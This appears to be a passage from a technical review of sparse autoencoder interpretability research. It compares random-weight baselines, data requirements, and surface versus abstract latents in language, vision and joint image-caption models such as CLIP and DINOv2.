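SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models can score almost as well on interpretability as those trained on trained models, and experiments by Heap and colleagues help explain why. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on layers throughout each model, from every layer in the smallest to every fourth layer in the largest, and scored descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE.

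As a further control, a trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so the same word had a different input each time. Scores for this control were close to chance. The models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, therefore scored well because each word still had a consistent input.

A simple calculation shows how random weights can preserve that structure. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

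$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries in $z$ are active, so an SAE can still find a latent for each common word. A real network also has non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that sparse structure can survive those too.

To tell such latents from more complex ones, they measured how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

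$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. A latent that responds only to "Fest" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to be lower, and it did not rise with depth in the same way.

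A latent can have high entropy without representing an abstract concept. One that responds to any word after an opening bracket would have high entropy. The latents in the noise control also had high entropy, though they showed no clear pattern. But only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

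An interpretability score for a text SAE needs to be compared with the score for an SAE trained on a model with random weights. Even with that comparison, an average score can hide the latents that matter.

### Whether removing surface patterns saves data

No study has shown that removing surface patterns lets an SAE learn abstract features from less data. Dooms and Wilhelm come closest with a six- to tenfold speedup, but they measured it on reconstruction, and the table itself reconstructs the surface patterns. They did not check whether one of their example latents, for a health hazard, appeared any sooner.

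*Beyond Token Scale* used the same billion tokens for every SAE, so it can't show how much data each one needed. It does show how much the number of training examples depends on the unit counted. Mean-Chunk trained on only about 5 million chunk averages, or 77 per latent, while BatchTopK trained on a billion token activations, or about 15,000 per latent. Like an image's class token, a chunk average summarizes a whole input in one vector. But each average draws on about 200 tokens, and the language model still had to process all billion tokens. Repeating the census on SAEs trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the text would show whether abstract features need that much text.

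The census can also be used to estimate roughly how much crowding by surface patterns could matter. If 17.2% of latents are abstract at any width, an ordinary SAE has to be about 5.8 times ($1/0.172$) as wide as one with only abstract latents to have the same number of abstract latents. Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of unique activations needed for good reconstruction grows roughly in proportion to width, so the ordinary SAE might also need about 5.8 times as much data. Crowding alone could account for a thousandfold difference in data only if just one latent in a thousand were abstract.

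This estimate could be too high or too low. The share of abstract latents may fall as SAEs get wider, which would increase the factor. But many of the latents that failed the census had no clear pattern and may be unrelated to surface features, which would reduce it. Surface patterns could also slow the learning of abstract ones in ways unrelated to width, for example by dominating the reconstruction error early in training.

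Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, using either one million or one billion tokens. With a million tokens, interpretability was only slightly lower in the earliest layers but dropped sharply in deeper ones. In their main runs on the same model, with 100 million tokens, scores did not fall overall with depth. The SAEs trained on a million tokens therefore did worst in the layers where latents are usually less tied to single words, as the argument predicts.

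Fry trained an SAE near the end of CLIP on a similar number of activations and found latents for France and the 1950s. But his examples were hand-picked, while Heap and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen latents. Their million-token SAEs also explained much less variance than the billion-token ones. They may have needed more training steps as much as more text, since Koriagin and colleagues got fairly good reconstruction by training repeatedly on the same million activations.

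## Surface patterns and abstract concepts in vision autoencoders

In 2024, Fry, Rao and colleagues, and Daujotas all trained SAEs on late class tokens or final embeddings from CLIP, which learned from captions, so abstract features should have been easy to find. Yet Fry's SAE also had latents for surface features such as pixelation. If vision models represent mostly abstract concepts, SAEs should also find abstract features in earlier layers, in patch tokens and in models trained without captions.

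### Curves and edges in early layers

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The published latents are mostly surface features, such as brightness gradients, boundaries and curves.

Earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle, but some angles had no matching neuron. Gorton showed the network artificial curves with many angles and radii. Some SAE latents matched the known neurons, and others responded to the missing angles. Another neuron responded to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each angle and one for both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the latent for both angles became weaker and the other two became stronger, which suggests that the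 combined latent was a fault of the SAE.

Vision SAEs can therefore learn many latents for surface patterns, much as text SAEs learn many for single words. Gorton gives examples of these surface-pattern latents but doesn't estimate what share of the dictionary they make up.

The SAEs trained on about 13 million unique activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet image and repeated for a total of 5 billion presentations. Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often, because backgrounds mostly produce small ones. Without a smaller run for comparison, it isn't clear whether curve detectors need nearly that much training.

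### CLIP and DINOv2 compared

Stevens and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a model that learned from captions (CLIP) with one that didn't (DINOv2). They trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 11 of 12 in each model. They trained each SAE on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet-1k, or about 78 patches per image and 4,100 activations per latent. They tried three sparsity penalties and three learning rates and chose between them by looking at the latents, so the two SAEs may differ in sparsity.

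To find a latent for a concept, they highlighted the patches of an image that showed the concept, such as a flag. They summed each latent's activation over those patches, took the few latents with the highest sums, and looked at the ImageNet images that activated each of them most.

| Latent in CLIP | Active on | Not active on | Closest latent in DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, the flag, Copacabana's pavement pattern | Machu Picchu, the Argentine flag | Top images are lamps |
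| Germany | Brandenburg Gate, the national team's kit, Oktoberfest | Belgian flag | No example published |
| United States | Portrait of George Washington | Portrait of Louis XIV | No example published |
| Crashes | Car and plane crashes, cartoon crashes, damaged metal | No example published | Missed some crashes, and its top images don't show crashes |

The pictures in the "not active on" column rule out simpler explanations. A latent for flags would have responded to Argentina's flag, and a latent for old portraits would have responded to Louis XIV's portrait. Stevens and colleagues report finding no comparable country latents in DINOv2. They also found DINOv2 latents that each responded to a visual aspect of a crash, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons.

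The examples are few, and Stevens and colleagues found them by starting with striking latents in CLIP and looking for counterparts in DINOv2. Starting with striking latents in DINOv2 might have turned up concepts that CLIP's SAE lacked. Counting the abstract latents in a random sample from each SAE would show whether CLIP has more of them overall.

They also tested whether latents affect what a model does. The method has five steps:

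1. Encode an activation with the SAE and record the reconstruction error.
2. Change the activation of one latent.
3. Decode the result and add the recorded error back.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited activation.
5. Compare the new output with the original.

Adding the error back ensures that any change in the output comes from the edited latent and not from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

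In CLIP, suppressing a latent for blue feathers changed a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing one for yellow feathers changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing a latent for sand made a segmentation model label the beach as earth or water but left its labels for the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. Suppressing a latent for cars removed all the cars and a van from the segmentation of another scene.

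These tests show that the latents for feathers, sand and cars influence the output. Stevens and colleagues didn't publish a similar test for Brazil or crashes, so the only evidence for the abstract latents is that they respond to the right pictures. The researchers could suppress the Brazil latent and check whether CLIP still matches a photograph of Rio to a caption that mentions Brazil.

### Whether captions are the cause

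Captions are a plausible cause of the difference, since the captions of a flag and a beach may both mention Brazil. DINOv2 is trained without captions, so little in its training would link the two unless they often appear together or with the same other things.

CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different collections of images, and DINOv2 may have seen fewer pictures of Brazil. The CLIP model uses 16-pixel patches, while the DINOv2 model uses 14-pixel ones. The result may also depend on the particular SAE, because a second SAE trained on the same model can find different latents. A missing latent doesn't prove that DINOv2 lacks the concept, because several latents together might represent it. A simple classifier trained to recognise Brazilian scenes from DINOv2's activations would be a better test.

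To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would need two vision models with the same architecture and training images, only one of which was trained with captions. They would then train several SAEs on each.

DINOv2 represents more than textures and edges. Its latents for sand, toilets, beds and cars group things by kind, although members of each group usually share some visual features. The examples from Stevens and colleagues suggest that captions help most with concepts whose instances look nothing alike.

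*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of DINOv2, found many kinds of features. It trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on 1.4 million ImageNet images, with an average of eight latents active per token. It identified which latents mattered for three tasks by multiplying each latent's average activation by its effect on the task's output. Segmentation relied on latents for object boundaries, and depth estimation on latents for three families of visual cues to distance. Some latents active on particular tokens responded to lighting or motion blur across the whole image.

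Classification used a wider range of latents, including what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on the target object. A latent like this isn't an abstract concept like France, but a simple rule about colour or texture wouldn't explain it either.

Captions may also help less directly than the Brazil example suggests. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that words for concrete things were far more common than words such as "angry" in the captions used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The paper proposes that the model recognises anger through concrete signs of it, such as fire and an upset face.

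To test this, Ding and colleagues collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP block from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. They traced which features contributed to the model's recognition of each word. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before abstract ones. When an icon contained the written word, the model recognised it by a different route, through features for text. When they intervened on the intermediate features, recognition changed, so those features contribute to it.

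An SAE trained on one layer covers only one stage of this process, so the abstract latents Fry found in a late layer don't show that vision models are more abstract than language models overall.

### Local and image-wide latents

The choice between patches and the whole image has a similar effect. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, trained one SAE on CLIP's final image embedding and another on patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. They report that the image SAE tends to capture high-level meaning, while the patch SAE tends to capture finer, localised parts. They then learned a set of links that predict each image latent from a few patch latents.

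Benou and Riklin Raviv checked the links using photographs with labels for 11 broad categories and their parts, such as birds with their wings and tails. They picked the latents that best matched each label. With BatchTopK SAEs, the learned links included 89% of the correct pairs of category and part, and 90% of the links were correct. Links based only on which latents were active together included 63% of the correct pairs. Image latents can evidently represent things that patch latents represent in pieces. But the test used only latents chosen to match the labels, so it doesn't show how many of the others are abstract.

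Even an SAE trained only on patches can learn features of the whole image. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, separated the two kinds with a measure they call the contextual dependency score. For each latent, they took the five images that activated it most and made two crops of each, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most of the patches in the two crops contain exactly the same pixels, so a latent that depends only on local content should be active in the same places. The score is

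$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}(A_m, B_m)$$

where $A_m$ and $B_m$ are maps of the latent's activation over the shared patches, each scaled to add up to one. The earth mover's distance, EMD, is the average distance that activation has to travel to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared area.

For example, CLIP ViT-B/16 divides an image into 14 by 14 patches, so the crops share 13 by 13 of them and $D$ is about 18.4. If all of a latent's activation moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 and the score for that image is 0.27. Ro and colleagues counted latents in this model as image-wide if they scored above 0.14, where the main cluster of low scores ended.

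| Model | Latents | Local | Image-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 24,576 | 71% | 29% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32,768 | 85% | 15% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 32,768 | 68% | 32% |

Most latents were local, although these SAEs were trained on CLIP's final layer. The image-wide latents were active mainly on the few patch tokens with very large activations. These tokens often change position when the crop moves. Ro and colleagues found a similar division in SigLIP2 (a newer version of SigLIP), DINOv2 and DeiT-III. The last two are trained without captions, so the division doesn't depend on captions.

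The local and image-wide latents also had different uses. When Ro and colleagues removed the local latents' contribution from ViT-B/16, a segmentation score fell from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the image-wide latents barely changed it (26.0). The effect of removing the local latents on classification varied between models. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 64.9% in ViT-B/16 but rose from 80.7% to 82.9% in the model with larger images.

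The examples suggest that how much of an image a latent covers is a poor guide to whether it represents a surface feature or an abstract concept. Local latents often marked a specific object and had top images with a clear common theme, while the top images for many image-wide latents had less in common. Some image-wide latents may represent abstract concepts that are hard to see from a few pictures, and others may have no clear meaning.

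The score also measures movement between crops, not how much of the image a latent uses. A latent for night scenes that is equally active on every patch would have the same map in both crops, so it would score zero and count as local even though it describes the whole picture. The true share of image-wide latents could therefore be higher than the table's figure.

### A monosemanticity score

A latent is monosemantic if it stands for one thing. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured this by checking whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. For latent $k$, the score is

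$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. Suppose a latent has activations of 1, 1 and 0.1 on three images. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the third. The score is $(0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/1.2$, or about 0.78. The third image lowers the score only a little because the latent's activation on it is low.

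To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two latents or neurons and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 pairs, with three answers each, the majority chose the higher-scoring one 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 57%, barely better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

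SAE latents scored much higher than CLIP's own neurons, which averaged 0.01. Pach and colleagues report in their appendix that the average for BatchTopK SAEs on the class token with four latents per dimension rose from 0.04 at layer 11 to 0.20 at layer 22. So Fry's choice of layer was favourable even by this measure.

A high score doesn't mean a latent is abstract. The highest-scoring latents included one for close-ups of koalas and one for hockey, each with images that look very much alike. Fry's France latent activated on both a football kit and a fighter jet, which would probably lower its score because DINOv2 is unlikely to represent them similarly. The latents that made the 2024 experiment surprising can therefore score poorly. Using CLIP's embeddings instead might help with countries, but the people in the study also judged how similar the pictures looked.

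The score doesn't reliably pick out surface features either. A latent for motion blur might respond to cars, dogs and dancers, and so score as badly as one for a historical era. This makes it hard to interpret a comparison between CLIP and WebSSL, a vision model trained without captions. In Matryoshka SAEs of the same relative width, the best latent scored 0.89 for CLIP and 0.92 for WebSSL. That could mean captions make little difference to how focused the latents are, but it doesn't show that WebSSL has abstract latents like Fry's.

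Extreme scores may also come from latents that respond to very few images. In the widest SAEs, the best score was 1.00 and the worst was about −0.1. If a latent is equally active on $N$ images, its lowest possible score is $-1/(N-1)$, because a large set of vectors can't all point away from one another. Such a latent could score −0.11 only if it responded to about ten images or fewer. A score of 1.00 could come from a latent that responds to two nearly identical photographs, which would be a poor example of a concept.

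### How many examples each kind needs

None of these experiments tests whether abstract visual features need fewer examples than surface ones. Gorton, Stevens and colleagues, and Ro and colleagues each report only one amount of SAE training data. Ro and colleagues trained on four patches per ImageNet image, or about 5 million activations, and found both local and image-wide latents, but they didn't check which kind would still appear with less data.

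There is reason to expect the opposite, because surface patterns can appear far more often than abstract concepts. Suppose an edge at a certain angle appears in one patch in 100, and a particular country appears in one image in 10,000. With 196 patches per image, a thousand images would contain about 2,000 examples of the edge but have only about a 10% chance of including the country. An SAE trained on patches would then need far more images to learn the country than the edge.

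An SAE is also trained on activations rather than images. If CLIP already represents France with its own direction, the SAE has to separate that direction from the others active at the same time, but it doesn't have to learn what a fighter jet and a football kit have in common. The number of examples this takes should depend on how strong and how common the feature is and which other features accompany it, not on how abstract it is in itself.

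Training an SAE on the class token can require less data, because the SAE doesn't have to use latents for every edge and texture in the patches. This reduction would come from the choice of activations, not from abstract features being easier to learn.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the class token at different layers and stages of a vision transformer's training. Features in deeper layers became stable earlier than those in shallow layers. This describes how the vision transformer learns, not how many activations an SAE needs once the transformer has finished training. Depth is also only a rough guide to abstraction, so the result is weak evidence that abstract features stabilise earlier.

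A direct test would start with an SAE trained on a large and varied set of images. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment would label each of the SAE's latents as surface or abstract. Researchers would then train new SAEs on smaller and smaller sets of images and record when each latent disappeared. They would have to compare abstract and surface latents that are active equally often, since otherwise the result might only show that common features are easier to learn than rare ones.

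## Image and text runs on one scale

Dividing the number of unique activations by the dictionary width lets us compare runs whose data was counted in different units. The first four runs in the table are Fry's SAE, the two SAEs that Daujotas trained, and Stevens and colleagues' patch run. The fifth is one SAE from *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*. The text runs on Llama are by Koriagin and colleagues, and the last two runs are the BatchTopK SAE from *Beyond Token Scale* and the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained.

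| Training data | Images or tokens | Unique activations | Latents | Live latents | Unique activations per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP class token, ImageNet | 1.28 million images | 1.28 million | 65,536 | all, but nearly all redundant | 20 |
| CLIP embedding, ImageNet | 1.4 million images | 1.4 million | 163,840 | 58,000 | 9 |
| CLIP embedding, LAION | 5 million images | 5 million | 81,920 | 60,620 | 61 |
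| CLIP patches, ImageNet | 1.28 million images | 100 million | 24,576 | – | 4,100 |
| CLIP, all positions, LAION | 4.5 million images | 1.2 billion | 65,536 | over 99.9% | 18,000 |
| Llama, smallest set tested | 1 million tokens | 1 million | 64,000 | – | 16 |
| Llama, where reconstruction levels off | 80 million tokens | 80 million | 64,000 | – | 1,250 |
| Qwen3.5, web text | 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 65,536 | – | 15,000 |
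| GPT-4 | 40 billion tokens | 40 billion | 16 million | – | 2,500 |

The vision runs differ by a factor of about 2,000, mostly because some took one activation from each image and others took many. That range is larger than the gap between vision and text that surprised Arthur. The suite gave each latent more activations than any text run in the table, but patches from the same image resemble one another, so 18,000 activations per latent overstates how much new information each latent had.

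Counting only live latents raises the figures for Daujotas's runs to 24 and 82. It doesn't change the figure for Fry's SAE, because even its redundant latents counted as alive. If, for example, 5,000 of its latents were not redundant, there were about 256 activations per non-redundant latent.

### What becomes of the thousandfold gap

A thousand times Fry's 1.28 million activations is 1.28 billion, which happens to be the length of Koriagin and colleagues' longest runs. Their SAE with 64,000 latents was about as wide as Fry's. It reconstructed Llama's activations almost as well when the 1.28 billion presentations came from only 80 million different activations. The gap therefore depends on how good the text SAE has to be:

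| Standard for a text SAE with 64,000 latents | Unique activations | Compared with Fry's 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice, with a new activation each time | 1.28 billion | 1,000 times |
| Explained variance within 0.005 of the best | 80 million | 63 times |
| Explained variance within 0.010 of the best | 40 million | 31 times |
| 88% of the best explained variance | 1 million | 0.8 times |

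The figure for 0.010 comes from runs with 640 million presentations, and the last row from runs with 128 million.

The SAE in the last row closely matches Fry's. It had 32 active latents per activation and his had 26, so both training sets held about 500 latent activations per latent. But the text SAE went through its million activations 128 times. Nobody examined what its latents represented, so it is unknown whether any were as abstract as Fry's latent for France.

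Counting separate sources instead of activations reverses the gap. If the web pages that Koriagin and colleagues used averaged 1,000 tokens and they kept every token, their 80 million activations would have come from 80,000 pages, a sixteenth of the number of images that Fry used. Their set of one million activations would have come from only 1,000 pages, which would miss many of the subjects found in a million photographs.

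None of these ratios measures how many concepts an SAE recovered. 80 million is the point where more text barely improves reconstruction, while 1.28 million is just the size of ImageNet. Fry's SAE might have kept improving up to 80 million images, which would leave vision with no advantage, or levelled off at 100,000, which would make the advantage more than 63-fold.

The number of latents ImageNet can support depends on whether the autoencoder trains on class tokens alone or on all positions. At the text figure of 1,250 activations per latent, the class tokens would be enough for about 1,000 latents. According to OSU NLP Group, all positions of a ViT-B/16 give about 240 million activations from the same images, which would be enough for about 190,000 latents.

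An average per latent also doesn't reflect how unevenly concepts occur, so two SAEs with the same average can differ greatly in how many rare concepts they find.

### One dictionary for images and captions

CLIP and similar models turn each image and each caption into one vector in a shared space, so researchers can train a single SAE on both. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, another model trained on images and text. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, or about 146 per latent. COCO has about five captions for each image, so these embeddings probably describe far fewer than 600,000 separate scenes.

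In a reproducibility test, five SAEs trained on SigLIP2 with different seeds had an average matched similarity of only 0.16 over all latents. The average was 0.92 among the 512 latents with the highest energy, meaning the highest average activation over the dataset, and these accounted for about 99% of all activation. If their similarity was the same in the full comparison, the other 3,584 latents averaged only about 0.05, which is no better than chance.

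Some of the unstable latents still had a clear meaning, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. The high-energy latents stood for common things, such as "red" or "two women". There are 146 embeddings per latent if we count the whole dictionary, but about 1,170 if we count only the 512 latents that carry nearly all the energy.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also came close to varying the amount of image and text data within one model. They trained SAEs on seven mixtures, ranging from five images per caption to five captions per image. Mixtures with more captions produced more text latents, but every mixture produced similar high-energy latents for both images and captions. If the total amount of data stayed the same, these latents still appeared when the amount of image or caption data was cut to a fifth of its maximum.

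However, they judged this from two-dimensional maps of the latents. They did not count how many image latents and text latents disappeared as each kind of data became scarcer. Those counts would have shown whether one modality needs more examples than the other.

To find out which latents images and captions share, they calculated a modality score for each latent $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

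A latent with an average activation of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. A latent scores 1 if it responds only to images and 0 if it responds only to captions. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, with some around 0.5. When latents were weighted by energy, almost all of the weight was near 0 or 1. The latents that contribute most to the reconstruction therefore respond almost entirely to images or almost entirely to captions, even though these models learned to connect the two.

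This doesn't mean the models have separate concepts for pictures and words. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested how well each latent's direction could tell image embeddings from caption embeddings. Many directions did little better than guessing, so they had little to do with modality.

They attribute the contradiction to how an SAE selects its active latents. Suppose captions about bananas reach up to 0.40 along a latent's direction, pictures of bananas reach up to 0.28, and a latent needs at least 0.30 to be among the most active. Only captions will activate that latent, although its direction fits the pictures almost as well, so the SAE needs a separate latent for the pictures.

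A bridge score finds image and text latents that correspond to each other. It multiplies how strongly the two latents activate together on matching image-text pairs by how similar their directions are. One image latent for surfboards was linked to a group of text latents for related descriptions. A single concept can therefore take up several latents in a joint dictionary, so the number of latents is a poor measure of the number of concepts.

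### The same concept in two directions

Selection may not be the only cause of the split. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the models themselves represent the same concept differently for images and for text. For CLIP, SigLIP2 and two models closely related to CLIP, they trained one SAE on COCO's images and another on its captions, then looked for latents active on matching pairs. Even when two latents' activations correlated at 0.8 or higher, their directions usually differed clearly.

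Latents that activate together could still stand for different things, such as surfboards and waves, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with COCO's object labels. For each of 65 categories, they separately chose an image latent and a text latent that distinguished examples of the category from everything else. The average cosine distance between the two was 0.511, which is a similarity of 0.489. A typical pair would therefore fall below the 0.7 cutoff that researchers use to match latents across seeds.

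Part of that distance must come from the SAEs, because matched latents from two SAEs trained on the same kind of data also differ. But training noise alone doesn't explain it, since Lee and colleagues found that image and text latents were further apart than matched latents from two image SAEs or two text SAEs.

An SAE trained only to reconstruct has a good reason to split such a concept. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between its image direction and its text direction. A single latent pointing halfway between them leaves a squared error of

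$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

times the squared strength of the concept, for images and text alike. At $\rho = 0.489$, that is about 26%. Two latents, one for each direction, leave no error. Lee and colleagues proved that separate latents are close to the best solution when concepts are sparse and the dictionary has at least two latents per concept. In a narrower dictionary, some directions have to share a latent. The SAE then tends to merge directions that are close together, which may belong to different concepts.

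On this account, a joint dictionary could need twice as many latents as there are concepts. If the data needed grows with width as it does for text, the dictionary might also need about twice as much data, though nobody has tested this.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, attribute part of the split to the training objective instead. They prove that if a dictionary keeps images and captions completely separate, another dictionary exists in which every matching pair shares some activation. But the new dictionary can have one extra latent for every pair in the dataset, which would be about three million for CC3M, the dataset they used. The proof therefore doesn't show that a shared dictionary of practical size exists.

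Their experiments are more informative. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on CLIP's embeddings of CC3M images and captions, and added a penalty that is lower when a picture and its caption use the same latents:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the activations of latent $i$ on the picture and on the caption. A second version also hid the same random selection of latents from both at each training step, which forced the SAE to use others. On 10,000 new pairs, both versions had more latents that responded to both images and captions, and fewer dead latents, than an ordinary TopK SAE.

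Kaushik and colleagues then classified each image by comparing its latents with those of the written class names, which works only if images and text share some latents.

| Classification accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With the penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| With the penalty and hidden latents | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
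| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

All three SAEs were trained on the same embeddings, so the number of shared latents depends partly on the training method. That number is therefore not a measure of how many concepts CLIP itself shares between images and text.

Forcing latents to be shared increases reconstruction error if the directions differ. For one concept with a strength of 1 and $\rho = 0.489$, the penalty is $2\lambda$ with two latents and about $1.22\lambda$ with one shared latent. Sharing adds 0.511 to the total reconstruction error, so the SAE merges the two latents only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.66. When $\lambda$ is above 1.22, leaving the concept out gives the lowest loss.

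Lee and colleagues compared the options on CLIP, again training on CC3M and giving every method the same total number of parameters. For the method in the last row, they trained separate SAEs for images and captions, then paired the latents by how often they were active together.

| | Reconstruction error on COCO | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
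| One SAE with the sharing penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Separate SAEs kept reconstruction error low and were much better at finding captions, although the sharing penalty gave slightly better classification. Separate SAEs are also better for comparing data requirements. Image and text features don't compete for the same latents, so a shortage of captions can't affect what the image SAE learns.

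### What a shared space holds constant

Image and caption embeddings are much easier to compare than Fry's class tokens and Llama's token activations. Each input gives one activation, the activations have the same number of dimensions, and the captions describe the scenes in the images. Researchers can also use the same SAE settings for both. But CLIP computes the two kinds of embedding with separate networks, which may arrange their features differently.

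Captions also cover far fewer subjects than general web text, and many subjects in web text can't be shown in a photograph. A typical COCO caption is one sentence about what is visible in a photograph, with no computer code, legal citations or long arguments. Several captions may describe the same picture in slightly different words.

Another difference is that CLIP's text encoder summarizes a whole caption in one vector to match it to a picture, while a language model predicts the next word. The encoder therefore benefits less from representing short word sequences. Its embeddings are more like the chunk averages in *Beyond Token Scale* than the token activations on which most text SAEs train.

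If an image SAE and a caption SAE needed the same amount of data, that would be evidence against a large difference between vision and language as such. An SAE for ordinary text could still need more, because caption embeddings probably contain fewer surface patterns.

An SAE on a language model that also accepts images avoids some of these problems. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on one such model, Qwen2.5-VL. Each SAE learned from image patches and text tokens at the same layer, and each patch or token counted as one activation. At layer 15, the monosemanticity score averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues conclude that latents with a single meaning are harder to learn for images, the opposite of what readers took from Fry's experiment.

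The two scores may not be comparable, though. A text latent for one exact word would probably score well. Two unrelated passages may also get a higher similarity score than two unrelated pictures, so each score needs its own baseline.

The low image score also depends on how the SAE is trained. In an ordinary SAE, a latent for a park bench may also respond to the grass around the bench. Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring, related patches into regions and added a penalty that encouraged each latent to cover one region. At layer 15, the penalty raised the overlap between a latent's patches and the matching object from 0.516 to 0.594, on a scale from 0 to 1.

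Patches and text tokens still have different roles in Qwen2.5-VL. A separate vision network processes the patches first, and the language model learns to predict text from them but not to predict more patches. Its training therefore does little to make it represent visual details that never affect the text.

Lee and colleagues' separate SAEs would be a good starting point for measuring data requirements directly. Researchers could train an image SAE and a caption SAE on 10,000, 100,000 and a million matching pairs, and record the smallest dataset at which each SAE has a latent for a given COCO category. They would need to compare categories that are equally common in the pictures and the captions. They could also train a third SAE on CLIP's embeddings of short passages from general web text to test how much the result depends on using captions.
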